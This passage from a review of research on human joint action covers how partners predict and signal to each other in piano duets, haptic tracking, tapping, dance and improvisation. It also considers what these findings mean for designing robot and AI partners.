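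Ragert and colleagues attribute this to the different timescales involved. Musicians' heads and bodies tend to move with whole bars and phrases. A pianist who has practised both parts knows where her partner's phrases begin and end, so the two can move together from the start, even without seeing each other. The exact timing of a note depends more on the partner's style. Having practised her partner's part alone, she expects it to sound the way she plays it. Some notes then come slightly earlier than she expects and others slightly later, which makes the asynchronies more variable but no larger on average.

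The finding about note timing needs more support. Ragert and colleagues excluded six of the 20 pairs from that analysis, five of them because their asynchronies were unusually large, and the difference in variability was only just statistically significant. If the disadvantage arose because pianists expected their own style, it should have shrunk as they got used to their partners, but pairs improved at about the same rate in both conditions. With 14 pairs, the experiment may have been too small to detect a change in the gap.

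A brain-imaging experiment that Zhang and colleagues review suggests another way a detailed partner model could hinder joint action. Rehearsing the partner's part seemed to give pianists more specific expectations about how it would sound. When small asynchronies violated strong expectations, the pianists adjusted less to the partner's latest interval. They may have treated the unexpected sound as unreliable and trusted their own plan, but this is an interpretation, because the experiment did not manipulate reliability.

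### Working out a partner's goal through touch

Two people carrying a table can feel each other's movements through it. A push or pull contains information about where the other person is and perhaps where they are trying to go.

Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017) investigated this in *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner’s goal to enhance their movements*, using data from pairs of people who each held the handle of their own robotic device. Both partners tried to keep their cursors on the same randomly moving target. Each had a separate screen showing the target and their own cursor but not their partner's. In half of the ten one-minute trials, the devices simulated an elastic band between the partners' hands.

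Both partners tracked the target better when the band connected them. This was true even for someone whose partner was worse at the task. According to a questionnaire, participants were not aware that they were connected to another person, so any use they made of the information was probably not deliberate.

Takagi and colleagues simulated four explanations and compared them with the data:

| What each person follows | Effect on the better partner | Effect on the worse partner |
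|---|---|---|
| Their own view of the target, while the band pulls on them | No improvement | Improves |
| The partner's hand whenever it is nearer the target | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| A weighted average of the target and the partner's hand | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| A weighted average of their own estimate of the target and the partner's | Improves | Improves |

Only the last explanation matched what people did. The partner's hand is a poor guide, probably because it lags behind the target. The partner's aim is more useful because it provides a second estimate of where the target is going.

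A second opinion can help even if it is less accurate than one's own. The best way to combine two estimates with independent errors is to give more weight to the more reliable one:

weight on own estimate = σₚ² / (σₒ² + σₚ²)

Here σₒ² is the variance of the errors in one's own estimate, and σₚ² is the variance of the errors in the partner's. Suppose one person's estimates are typically wrong by 1 centimetre and her partner's by 2. The variances are 1 and 4, so she should put 80 percent of the weight on her own estimate and 20 percent on his. The combined estimate would typically be wrong by about 0.9 centimetres, which is slightly better than her own estimate and much better than his.

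Takagi and colleagues then built this explanation into a robot and had 12 people use it as a partner. The robot was better than the average person in one session, equally good in another and worse in the third. People's tracking improved with all three versions, by about as much as it did with a human partner. Those who had practised with a person or the robot were also more accurate when they later tracked alone than people who had only practised alone.

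This is strong evidence that people learn more from touch than the position of a partner's hand. But both partners were following the same target, which made the other person's goal unusually useful. If one had been following a different target, averaging the two goals could have led both to aim for the wrong place.

Pairs don't always need to estimate a partner's goal, either. Takagi, Beckers and Burdet (2016), in *Motion Plan Changes Predictably in Dyadic Reaching*, studied pairs who reached for a target while rigidly connected. The pairs moved very consistently, and their movements were explained well by a model in which each person followed a fixed plan regardless of what the partner did. Estimating a partner's goal may be more useful when a target moves randomly, because the partner can help to reduce the uncertainty this keeps creating, whereas people can plan a simple reach in advance.

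The benefits extend beyond pairs. Takagi, Hirashima and colleagues (2019), in *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement*, connected groups of up to four people and found that the better trackers still followed the target accurately. They suggest that people estimate the goal of the group as a whole. In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics of interaction*, a stiffer band between partners helped the worse partner more and did not reduce the better partner's accuracy, but the better partner had to work harder than when tracking alone.

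People also take account of a partner's task in responses that are too fast to be voluntary. In two experiments with 24 pairs each, two people moved their hands to steer a cursor that stayed halfway between them. Each had to bring the cursor into their own target, which could be narrow or wide, and both could see the two targets. Sometimes the cursor or the targets suddenly jumped 3 centimetres sideways. A person with a wide target did not need to correct for the jump, but within 180 to 230 milliseconds she pushed back harder if her partner's target was narrow than if it was also wide. When the cursor jumped, people with narrow targets corrected less if their partner's target was also narrow than if it was wide, as if they expected the partner to make part of the correction.

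### Forming a partner model with practice

In many joint tasks, people don't know what their partner is trying to do and have to learn what to expect over repeated attempts. *Computational joint action* models this as a running estimate of the partner's next action. In its simplest form, the update is:

xₜ₊₁ = A × [xₜ + K × (yₜ − xₜ)]

Here xₜ is what the player expected the partner to do on trial t, and yₜ is what the player observed. K is the share of the difference between them that the player uses to update the estimate. It is larger when observations are reliable or when the player thinks the partner is changeable. A is how much of the estimate the player carries over to the next trial. If a player expects her partner to pass 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle but he passes at 16, then with K at 0.5 and A at 1 she will expect 13 next time. She then chooses the movement that should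 work best for her if he does what she expects. The estimate covers only his next action, not his goals or beliefs.

The researchers tested the model on a task in which a virtual spring connected two players' hands. Both players moved from the same starting point to the same destination, but each had to pass through a point that only they could see. They had to keep the force in the spring low, which is easiest if they travel together through both points. In the first version, one order of passing through the points clearly took less effort. Pairs learned to use it, and those who could see their partner's cursor came closest to the ideal path. The model reproduced the gradual improvement even though the simulated players had no information about each other's points.

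In the second version, the two orders were equally good, so partners also had to settle on the same one. This was much harder, and only 16 of the 36 players learned to pass close to their partner's point. Some pairs kept switching between the two orders without agreeing. In other pairs, the partners ignored each other and put up with the pull of the spring. Showing the force on the screen made no significant difference.

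When the researchers fitted the model to each player, those who learned to coordinate appeared to get more reliable information about their partners, give it more weight, and hold on less to their earlier expectations. Players who failed to coordinate barely changed their predictions, so they were less likely to switch to a compatible order. The model did not fully capture these players' behaviour, so its estimates for them are less certain.

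Updating expectations quickly can make cooperation harder. The researchers also simulated the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can each catch a rabbit alone, or catch a more valuable stag if both go after it. The simulated players reliably cooperated only if they had good information about each other's moves and believed the other player was predictable. Players who thought their partner was erratic responded too much to the latest move and chose the rabbit. Expectations that change slowly help when the partner is already cooperating, but they can leave two people stuck when they still need to find a compatible plan.

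### Anticipating one's own actions

Most of these tasks make it hard to tell whether people are predicting their partner's actions or the results of their own. In *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction*, Putra and Kano tried to separate the two with a game similar to table tennis. Players hit a ball against a wall so that it bounced back onto a table. They did this alone for about three minutes and took turns with a partner for five or six. The final analysis included 70 people in 64 pairs, since many played with two partners.

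After a shot, players usually looked ahead to the place on the wall where they expected the ball to bounce. If they looked at the wrong place, they often made a second, corrective eye movement. These eye movements could therefore show how well a player predicted both her own shots and her partner's.

Putra and Kano defined good coordination as doing better together than the two players' individual skill implied. On average, players returned the ball 91 percent of the time alone and 85 percent of the time with a partner. Putra and Kano used a statistical model to estimate each pair's success together from the two players' average success when playing alone. They then compared the pairs who did better than this estimate (here called good pairs) with those who did worse (poor pairs), though a poor pair could still consist of two excellent players.

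The researchers trained a program to tell good pairs from poor ones using measurements from when people played alone, including their eye movements, swings, hits and heart rates, along with their age, height, gender, skill and how socially close the partners were. The most informative measurement was how similar the partners were in how accurately they anticipated their own shots, followed by how often the two players, on average, had to correct their gaze while the ball travelled to the wall. Using only these two measurements, the program classified 75 percent of the pairs correctly. Skill, social closeness and differences in age, height and gender were not among the 15 most useful measurements.

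The 75 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because Putra and Kano tested the simpler program on the same 64 pairs they had used to choose its two measurements. The simpler program classified 48 pairs correctly, only three more than the program that used every measurement. With so few pairs, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 63 to 84 percent. Similarity was also not the whole explanation, because the second measurement concerns how well the partners predicted on average, not how alike they were.

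Eye movements during the joint game showed that players in good pairs anticipated the results of their own shots more precisely and made fewer corrections. When receiving the ball, they also made fewer corrections, but they anticipated less precisely where it would land on the table. Putra and Kano conclude that success depended less on predicting the partner in detail than on making shots with predictable results. Players in good pairs also tended to hit the ball closer to the midpoint between them, which may have reduced the receiver's need for precise prediction.

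### Expectations or current evidence?

Putra and Kano also asked whether players relied on expectations they already had or on what had just happened. Their model treats a player's gaze error after her own shot as a mixture:

μ = (1 − w) × P + w × X

Here μ is the typical error the model predicts, P stands for the player's prior expectations, X is the current evidence, and w is the weight on that evidence. The estimated weight was 0.37 in good pairs and 0.81 in poor ones. Putra and Kano take this as a sign that good pairs relied more on internal models and less on what they were seeing.

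In the model, P comes largely from the errors that the player made when playing alone, and X comes from measurements of the preceding shot, including gaze errors, tracking of the ball and the swing. A low weight on evidence therefore means that her errors with a partner were close to her usual ones and depended less on the last shot. She may have had a good internal model, or may just have been a steady player whom the partner did not disturb.

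There is also a problem with the formula for the weight. As printed, it is:

w = σₑ² / (σₑ² + σₚ²)

Here σₑ² is the variance of the evidence and σₚ² is the variance of the prior expectations. The weight on the evidence rises as the evidence gets noisier, which is the reverse of weighting by reliability. If the evidence had four times the variance of the expectations, its weight would be 0.8 under this formula and 0.2 under the usual rule. Yet Putra and Kano describe their model as weighting each source by its precision, the inverse of its variance.

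The error may be only in the printed formula, in which case it doesn't affect the results. If the fitted model contained the same error, w would still be the share of the mixture that comes from recent events, so the two groups would not simply swap places. But the model would have had to give the noisier source more weight, which could have distorted both estimates. Until somebody checks the code, the difference between 0.37 and 0.81 is weaker evidence than the eye movements.

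The result also seems to conflict with *Computational joint action*, where the successful players relied more on current evidence, but the tasks were different. Players in the ball game already knew what to do and had about a second or less to do it, so a stable expectation was useful. In the spring task, partners had to discover a shared route over many trials, and a player who stuck to her first expectation might never find it.

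### Modelling the partner or resembling them

Some pairs may coordinate well because they are good at modelling each other, or because they are so similar that each person's predictions about her own actions also apply to the partner's. Putra and Kano favour the second explanation for their game, suggesting that each player behaved in ways the other implicitly expected. The results for duets with recordings and for pianists with similar preferred tempos also fit this explanation.

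Other evidence is hard to explain by similarity alone. The people who pushed back harder to help a partner with a narrow target were responding to a task different from their own. Ragert's pianists became more consistent with unfamiliar partners over six recordings, which suggests that they were learning about their partners, although they may also have been getting used to the music.

The two explanations can be combined. A person may start by assuming that her partner will act as she would, then revise the assumption as she learns how the partner differs. Even Takagi's model estimates a partner's goal by simulating the partner with the person's own forward model of the task. The model works well when the two people move in roughly the same way, but it might get the goal wrong if the partner moves very differently.

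We can't tell from these experiments how much each process contributes. Putra and Kano's study was correlational, so they measured how alike partners were but did not change it. They also did not preregister the study, which would have meant publicly committing to their analysis in advance. Some people played with a partner before they played alone, and the joint game could have made their later behaviour more similar. A better test would make partners less alike, for example by giving one of them an unfamiliar racket, and then let them practise together. If people learn to model each other, the disadvantage of being less alike should shrink as they learn how their partner plays, even if they still play differently.

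The answer matters for artificial partners that move or plan differently from people. If people coordinate mainly by being alike, a person playing with such a machine loses a source of good predictions that she normally has with another person. The machine has the same problem if it predicts her by assuming that she will act as it would. A program that had practised only with copies of itself, like a pianist who had played duets only with her own recordings, would have no practice at predicting a partner who acts differently.

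A machine can get better at predicting a person by learning a separate model of her, but that doesn't help her predict the machine. For her to predict it, its actions need to have the results she expects, even if it produces them in a completely different way. In the ball game, a robot could calculate its shots however it liked, provided that it sent the ball roughly where a well-matched human partner would have. This is still a conjecture. Takagi's robot coordinated well with people, but it followed a model of how people track a target, so the way it produced its movements was not very different from theirs. Putra and Kano propose studying physical interaction between people and robots next, to find out whether good coordination there also depends on the partners anticipating their actions in similar ways.

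## How do partners make themselves predictable?

A person can make herself easier to predict by doing the same thing in much the same way each time, or by changing a movement so that it shows her intention earlier. Being consistent requires almost no knowledge of the partner, but showing an intention only helps if the partner can see the movement and doesn't already know what it means.

### Being consistent

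In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), pairs of people responded to what they saw by pressing one of two keys. In two experiments they tried to press at the same moment, and in a third one person pressed just after the other. Response times varied less when people coordinated than when they did the same task alone, and pairs with less variable timing coordinated better. This link disappeared when two people sat side by side but did not intend to coordinate.

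Consistency helps because the gap between two people's actions depends on how much each person's timing varies. If two people take the same time on average, and their times vary independently with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(100² + 100²), or about 141 milliseconds. If both reduce their own standard deviation to 70 milliseconds, that of the gap falls to about 99. If only one does, it falls to about 122. So a person can improve coordination on her own, without knowing how her partner moves.

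People also responded faster when they were coordinating. In *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013) suggest that people sped up to respond more consistently, since quick responses tend to vary less. Variability still predicted how well pairs coordinated after the researchers controlled for average speed.

In the 2013 experiment, 12 pairs played a computer game in which each person moved a cursor to a shared target, trying to arrive at the same time as their partner. A tone sounded at each arrival. People moved faster and more consistently when a partition hid their partner's movements. The researchers then paired each person's attempts with randomly chosen attempts by the partner and recalculated the gaps between arrival times. The gaps grew more for pairs who had been able to see each other. This suggests that those pairs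 were adjusting to each other's individual movements, while pairs who could not see each other relied more on their own consistency.

People can also choose to be less predictable. In an experiment in *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action*, one person pressed a key and another then had to respond as quickly as possible. The first person's timing was much more predictable when she was trying to help than when she was trying to slow the other person down.

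### Exaggerating a movement

Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016), in *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, report results for 16 pairs in the same game, this time including the shape of each movement:

| Measure | Alone, before | Partner hidden | Partner visible | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the target | 705 ms | 603 ms | 659 ms | 576 ms |
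| Variability of that time | 152 ms | 108 ms | 125 ms | 111 ms |
| Curvature (area under the path) | 115 cm² | 115 cm² | 125 cm² | 120 cm² |
| Gap between the partners' arrivals | – | 119 ms | 109 ms | – |

When people could see each other, they took more curved paths, and pairs with more curved paths arrived closer together. When they couldn't, the pairs with steadier timing did better. Overall, the gap between arrivals did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

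People were about as steady playing alone at the end as they had been with a hidden partner, so practice may explain much of the improvement over their first solo attempts. The researchers varied whether the hidden or visible condition came first, so practice does not easily explain the difference between those two conditions.

Vesper and colleagues think people exaggerated the curves to communicate when they would arrive. The link between curvature and coordination remained after the researchers controlled for movement time, which counts against the simpler explanation that a longer path gives both people more time to adjust. This would be a slightly odd case of communication, because both people already knew where the target was.

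The evidence is clearer when one person knows something that the other doesn't. Vesper and Richardson (2014), in *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, asked pairs to tap a series of targets in synchrony, but told only the leader where the targets were. Leaders lifted their hands higher than they needed to, and the height depended on how far away the next target was, so followers could use it to work out where the movement would end. Leaders exaggerated the height only when the follower could see the whole movement.

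In a second experiment, independent observers predicted the target more easily when leaders had adjusted the height of their movements in this way. Leaders and followers also coordinated better with a full view, but followers could then see more of the ordinary movement too, so this doesn't show how much the exaggeration contributed.

Signals may also help a pair in later movements. *Interactional leader–follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions* found that leaders' signalling improved the pair's later performance. Leaders adjusted their signals based on what had happened in earlier attempts, while followers' imitation depended more on the leader's current movement.

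### What a signal costs

An exaggerated movement can take more effort, and it may be slower or less accurate. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, treat signalling as a trade in which a person accepts these costs to reduce her partner's uncertainty. Their example is a volleyball player who is about to pass the ball to the left or right, while a teammate watches her arm and tries to work out which. The teammate can combine what he sees with what he already expects by using Bayes' rule:

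P(left | movement) = P(movement | left) × P(left) / P(movement)

Suppose that early in a pass, a player's hand is on average 1 centimetre left of centre if she is passing left and 1 centimetre right of centre if she is passing right, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres either way. If her teammate thinks both passes are equally likely and sees her hand 1 centimetre to the left, he should be 62 percent confident that she will pass left. If she exaggerates and moves her hand 3 centimetres to the left, his confidence should rise to 82 percent. But if he was already 95 percent sure of a left pass before she moved, the same exaggeration raises his confidence only from 97 to 99 percent, which may not be worth the effort.

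In Pezzulo and colleagues' model, a player chooses how much to exaggerate a movement by weighing how far it departs from her usual one against how likely her partner is to recognise it. In their simulations, she exaggerated most near the beginning, where the movements for the two passes looked alike, and returned towards her usual movement by the end. A simulated observer recognised the action sooner and more accurately when she exaggerated.

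The researchers also compared the model with data from an experiment in which two people grasped a bottle-shaped object together, at either the top or the bottom. Leaders who knew where to grasp raised their hands more on the way to the top and lowered them more on the way to the bottom. The model fitted the data best when the exaggeration could change during the movement. Leaders may have stopped signalling once the follower seemed to understand, but the model does not show this, because the researchers estimated the exaggeration from the leaders' movements instead of deriving it from what followers did.

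A good signal also depends on which alternatives the partner is considering. With three possible targets, the simulated person had to exaggerate more, and for longer, to distinguish left from centre than left from right. If she wrongly assumes her partner is considering only left and right, she may stop signalling before he can rule out the centre. She therefore needs some idea of what he expects her to do, which requires a much richer model of him than being consistent does.

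### Cues and glances in piano duets

At the start of a duet, neither pianist can use the other's sound to predict the first note, so one of them often gives a visual cue. In *Communication for coordination*, Bishop and Goebl (2017) recorded nine pairs of pianists playing short passages. Before each one, the leader heard the tempo through headphones and then had to bring in the partner without speaking. Ten other musicians later watched some of the recordings, which showed the leaders as moving dots, and tapped along with the music.

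The following pianists tended to start playing just under one beat after the leader's head accelerated most sharply. Bishop and Goebl conclude that musicians get the beat partly from how the head speeds up and slows down. The musicians watching the recordings synchronised better with larger, smoother gestures and with leaders who had more ensemble or conducting experience. The larger gestures resemble the exaggerated movements in the tapping experiment, though Bishop and Goebl measured gesture size without asking pianists to exaggerate.

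Gestures that resembled the others in the set were generally harder to follow. The researchers had also expected the opposite, since people should be better at predicting movements like their own. But unusual gestures weren't reliably easier, since musicians missed the first note by an average of 0.88 beats with the least typical gesture and 0.35 beats with the most typical one. Gesture and experience together explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how well people synchronised with the first note.

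Visual cues help only if the partner is looking. Zhang and colleagues describe eye-tracking research in which pianists looked at each other more when the timing was unstable than when the rhythm was steady. When pianists could not hear each other, seeing each other still helped them come back in together after a long rest. But sound matters more overall, and coordination became much worse without it. A visible breath before an entry might also help, as it seems to in choirs, but Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has tested this directly in piano duets.

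### Making machines easier to read

Roboticists have used a similar idea to show people what a robot is about to do. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which an observer expects if she already knows the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets her work out the goal early. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups close together. A direct path is predictable, but for most of the way it looks much like a path to the other cup. A more legible path curves away from the other cup.

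Dragan and Srinivasa's method made the robot's path more legible but limited how far the path could depart from what people expected. In tests, novice users got better at identifying the robot's goal as long as the path stayed within this limit. When it went further, they became less confident about what the robot was doing. A signal can be so exaggerated that it is no longer informative.

*Music, body, and machine* draws on musicians' gestures to design movements for Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba, so that people can synchronise with it more easily.

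A machine can also announce what it will do. *The Need for Combining Implicit and Explicit Communication in Cooperative Robotic Systems* calls communication explicit when it uses speech or codified gestures, and implicit when an observer infers information from an action. In Overcooked, a message such as "I'll get the onions" could rule out most other jobs without sending the AI's cook on a longer route. But the person would have to read it while busy with something else, and it would mislead her if the AI then changed its plan. A sentence is also too slow to mark the exact moment of a musical entry. Announcements therefore seem better suited to choosing jobs and routes than to timing individual movements.

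### Does it matter whether people think the partner is human?

A virtual partner lets researchers change what people believe about a partner without changing how it behaves. Mills, Harry and colleagues (2019), in *Intentionality of a co-actor influences sensorimotor synchronisation with a virtual partner*, told people they were tapping with either another person or a computer. The partner was always a program, which changed tempo and corrected its errors by either a small or a moderate amount.

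People synchronised better with the more adaptive program. What they had been told about their partner also made a difference, but this depended on how adaptive the program was and whether they preferred a human or a computer partner. People therefore don't always coordinate better with a partner they think is human. Designers can improve coordination more dependably through the program's behaviour than through its label, since the effect of a label varies from person to person.

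### Joint agency

Joint agency is the feeling that "we", and not only "I", control an action and its result. For example, two pianists may feel that they produced a chord together, even though each knows which notes she played. In *Sense of agency in joint action*, Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues critically review a stronger idea called we-agency, in which a collective feeling of control replaces the individual one.

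A partner's predictability affects how much people feel they share control. In one experiment, participants produced sequences of tones at a set pace with two partners who were secretly working for the researchers. One partner's timing was very predictable and the other's was less so. Participants felt that they shared control more with the predictable partner, even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy and variability of the participants' own timing.

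Some researchers have also looked for a measure of agency that does not rely on asking people how they feel. When a person presses a button and hears a tone shortly afterwards, the delay tends to seem shorter if she pressed it intentionally. Experimenters can measure this effect, called intentional binding, by asking people to estimate the delay. Shorter estimates indicate stronger binding.

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* used this method with 46 students in 23 pairs. They held motorised arms that moved a cursor on a screen, and used the cursor to press a virtual button. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and the students estimated the delay. Each student did this alone, with the other student, and with a computer. In the joint conditions, the cursor stayed halfway between the two partners' positions, and students could feel a pull when their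 hand moved away from it.

Afterwards, students rated how strongly they felt they had pressed the button intentionally, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.6 when they acted alone, 0.2 with another person and −2.2 with the computer. But their average estimates of the delay did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so binding did not vary with how much control they said they had.

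In the human pairs, students who felt they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding than those who did not. In an exploratory analysis of the movements, most pairs had a consistent leader, and leaders showed stronger binding than followers. The researchers found no such pattern with the computer.

This is not evidence that people can share agency only with other people. The computer picked a button at random, pulled the student towards it and never switched to another. Almost everyone therefore reported little control, so the researchers had no high-agency group to compare with a low-agency one. A computer that sometimes gave way might have produced different results. The researchers also asked whether "I" pressed the button intentionally, so they did not measure the feeling that "we" had done so.

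The researchers suggest that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the timing of an action and its result. The computer moved smoothly and regularly, so students could anticipate the button press even though they had little influence over it. Other experiments support this explanation. In one, people showed a similar effect when they only watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. An AI partner could therefore produce strong binding just by moving regularly, even if the person felt dragged along.

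### Is a predictable partner just a metronome?

A metronome is about as predictable as a partner can be, but it cannot respond. Responding can make up for some loss of regularity, as it did for Konvalinka's pairs of tappers.

However, a partner does not always need to respond. In *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination* (Curioni, Vesper and colleagues, 2019), pairs of people sat on opposite sides of a glass panel and traced squares on it with a finger. The two squares overlapped, one turned 45 degrees from the other, and partners had to pass at the same time through the points where the lines crossed. This was fairly easy when both traced the same square, but when they traced different ones, one person had to slow down for a corner while the other was on a straight side.

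Ten pairs took part in each of three experiments, with these average gaps between the partners:

| Roles and vision | Same square | Different squares |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned roles, both could see | 80 ms | 210 ms |
| Leader and follower, both could see | 70 ms | 280 ms |
| Leader and follower, only the follower could see | 77 ms | 220 ms |

Pairs in which the leader could not see their partner, and so could not respond to them, did about as well as pairs in which both people adapted. The groups were too small to show that the two arrangements work equally well, but a steady partner who doesn't respond can be good enough in some tasks.

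Pairs with assigned roles did worst on different squares when both people could see. In that condition, followers cut corners to stay with the leader but did not adjust their speed as followers did when the leader couldn't see them. Curioni and colleagues suggest that followers expected a leader who could see them to do some of the adapting, while the leader concentrated on keeping the tempo. Seeing the follower may also have made the leader's movements less predictable. If followers did expect the leader to adapt, an artificial partner that appears responsive but isn't could be worse than one that obviously follows a fixed plan, because the person may wait for the partner to adapt.

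A fixed plan works only if the person can do all the adapting and the task allows it. It wouldn't help a singer who wants her accompanist to follow her when she slows down. A partner can adapt and still be predictable. If an accompanist always waits for the singer at the end of a phrase, she can predict what he will do even though his timing changes from one performance to the next.

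## How do people and machines coordinate in dance and improvisation?

A singer can predict that her accompanist will wait at the end of a phrase because they both know where the phrases end. But when two people improvise a dance, neither can infer the other's next movement from a plan, because nobody has decided on it yet.

Prediction alone is not enough either, because at least one partner has to contribute a movement of their own. If two people mirroring each other start out standing still, and each only predicts and matches the other's movement, they can stay perfectly synchronized without ever moving.

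Bishop (2018), in *Collaborative Musical Creativity*, uses an earlier study of a string quartet and a jazz sextet in rehearsal to make a related distinction. The musicians cooperated when they communicated to keep the music cohesive, and collaborated when they took creative risks and something new emerged. Bishop points out that most experiments on ensembles keep the timing fairly predictable and leave performers little room for creativity. It is therefore unclear how far findings about tapping and notated duets apply to improvisation.

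### The mirror game

The mirror game is a theatre exercise in which two people face each other and create the same movements at the same time. Noy, Dekel and Alon turned it into an experiment in *The mirror game as a paradigm for studying the dynamics* (2011). Each player moved a handle along a half-metre track, so the researchers could record both movements precisely. Nine pairs of actors and musicians, all with more than ten years' experience of improvising in groups, played nine one-minute rounds, alternating between having a named leader and having none. The researchers asked them to enjoy creating movement that was synchronised and interesting.

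Noy reports in *The Mirror Game* that the two players often stopped their handles within 100 milliseconds of each other, so they must have anticipated some of the stops. On average, expert improvisers were better synchronised when nobody led. People with no experience of improvising were better synchronised when one player led, and they used a smaller range of movements without a leader.

The leader moved smoothly, while the follower's hand characteristically wobbled around the leader's path two or three times a second. The follower was sometimes behind and sometimes ahead, so the average delay was close to zero. A follower can therefore seem perfectly synchronised on average while constantly making corrections.

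When there was no leader, the experts moved together without wobbling about 15 percent of the time. Noy calls this co-confident motion. It usually lasted 5 to 20 seconds, and pairs of novices almost never achieved it.

To explain it, the researchers modelled each player as a combination of a predictive part and a reactive part. Zhai, Alderisio and colleagues (2018), in *Design and Validation of a Virtual Player for Studying Interpersonal Coordination*, write the model as follows:

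dy/dt = Σ Aᵢωᵢ cos(ωᵢt) + f

df/dt = k(v − y)

Here y is the player's own velocity and v is the partner's. The sum is the predictive part, a mixture of five rhythms with frequencies ωᵢ. The player gradually adjusts the size of each rhythm, Aᵢ, until the mixture matches the partner's movement. The reactive part, f, builds up while the partner is moving faster than the player, at a rate set by k.

The equations show why reacting causes a wobble. If the player is too slow, f grows and speeds her up. When she reaches her partner's speed, f is still positive, so she overshoots and has to slow down. If the predictive part already matches her partner's motion, there is no speed difference for f to correct, and she moves smoothly. In simulations, two linked copies of the model also produced co-confident motion. Noy concludes that players synchronise so well because they temporarily stop reacting,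 though the simulations show only that this is possible.

Hart, Noy and colleagues (2014), in *Individuality and Togetherness in Joint Improvised Motion*, asked what happens to each person's own style in these moments. They divided the movements into strokes, from one stop to the next, and measured how the speed rose and fell within each. People had recognisable styles when they led, with a significant difference in 79 percent of comparisons between two players.

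In co-confident motion, the players' strokes became much more alike. The speed of each stroke rose and fell symmetrically, like half a sine wave, which is close to the smoothest way of moving back and forth. Strokes averaged 24 centimetres, compared with 36 when people led. Even two people who already moved alike could both change to the smoother stroke, so it was not a compromise between their styles. Hart and colleagues suggest that the smoother stroke may be easier to predict and agree on. If so, improvisers make themselves predictable much as people do when they reduce the variability of their key presses.

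The researchers defined co-confident motion partly by the absence of a wobble, so they might simply have been selecting smooth strokes. To check, they used a second definition based only on how well the players were synchronised, and reached the same conclusions. However, they analysed only the 30 of 55 games that contained enough co-confident motion. In those games it took up 17 percent of the time played without a leader, so the figure for all pairs would be lower. Players' co-confident strokes differed significantly from their strokes as leaders in only half of the 30 games.

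Larger groups may be able to do something similar. *Coordinated Interpersonal Behaviour in Collective Dance Improvisation* extended the game to four people and found that expert dance improvisers moved smoothly and in closely related ways. This was a pilot study, and the dancers had just done an exercise designed to encourage coordination.

### Music, sight and touch in dance

Two people dancing to the same song can move together without paying any attention to each other. To separate the music's influence from the partner's, Bigand, Bianco and colleagues recorded 70 people with no special training dancing freely in pairs (*The geometry of interpersonal synchrony in human dance*, 2024). Partners heard the same or different music through earphones, and either could or could not see each other.

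The researchers broke the dancing into 15 basic movements, which together accounted for over 95 percent of the variation. Hearing the same music mostly helped dancers synchronise forward-and-back movements, such as bobbing the head, while seeing their partner helped them synchronise hand gestures and side-to-side movements of the whole body. Only bouncing up and down, which followed the beat, became more synchronised in both cases.

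Bigand and colleagues found no sign that the effects of music and sight depended on each other. Partners synchronised some movements by sight even when they heard different music, and others through the music even when they could see each other. With 35 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small interaction between the two effects. Still, an artificial dance partner that tracked only a person's head bobs would get more information about how she was following the song than about whether she was adapting to her partner.

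Watching a partner may still take attention away from the music. *EEG of the Dancing Brain* reports that dancers' brain activity tracked the music less closely when they could see each other. This need not make their dancing worse, because in Bigand's experiment, seeing a partner did not reduce how much the music synchronized the dancers.

Many dancers can also feel their partner. For *Multi-person and multisensory synchronization during group dancing*, Chauvigné, Walton and colleagues (2019) recorded 13 expert folk dancers holding hands in a circle. The group became less synchronised when the researchers removed the music, the sight of the other dancers or the contact between them. Removing contact had the largest effect on horizontal movements, and it affected vertical ones too. Some of this effect may be mechanical, because dancers holding hands pull each other along whether or not they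 understand what the pull means.

Leaders in couple dances also signal their next movement by touch, using their arms to push and pull on the follower's upper body, as Chauvigné, Belyk and Brown explain in *Taking two to tango*. In Chauvigné (2017), *Neural and kinematic assessment of dance partnering as an ecological model*, trained couple dancers improvised with a partner by touch while in a brain scanner. Leading involved more activity in areas that control movement and start actions, while following involved more in areas for sensation and for understanding other people. This fits the idea that leaders mainly contribute movements and followers mainly interpret them, although followers have to move too.

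Experienced couples seem to use these forces differently. *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals* found larger and more distinct forces between two experts who were stepping together. The experts may have been communicating more clearly, perhaps because followers kept their arms stiff and so felt the leader's signals more strongly. Alternatively, the followers may have put less effort into predicting the next step and waited for the leader to move them.

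Partners can also develop these roles without instructions. In *Learning acquisition of consistent leader–follower relationships depends on implicit haptic interactions*, two people used robotic handles to carry a simulated beam while keeping it level. Nobody told them they were working with another person. Clear leaders and followers emerged only when the handles provided strong force feedback.

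A robot can take the follower's role in a simple dance. *Evaluation by Expert Dancers of a Robot That Performs Partnered Stepping via Haptic Interaction* describes a task in which the leader walks forwards or backwards while in contact with the robot, which has to use the forces it senses to determine where to go. The leader makes all the choices, so the robot has to interpret a signal but doesn't have to come up with movements itself.

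### Live jazz duets and recordings

Jazz pianists have to choose notes as well as timing. In *Coordination and Consonance Between Interacting, Improvising Musicians*, Setzler and Goldstone (2020) asked 28 professional pianists to improvise duets with no agreed key, tempo or structure. Both pianists played live in 50 duets, while in another 86 one pianist played along with a recording of a pianist from an earlier live duet. The pianists knew about both conditions but did not know which one they were in.

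Of the 26 pianists whose ratings the researchers compared, 24 found it easier to coordinate in the live duets and 21 thought the music was better. The researchers also played short clips to 122 listeners, some of them jazz musicians. The listeners enjoyed the live duets slightly more and thought they were better coordinated, even though they could not reliably tell which were live.

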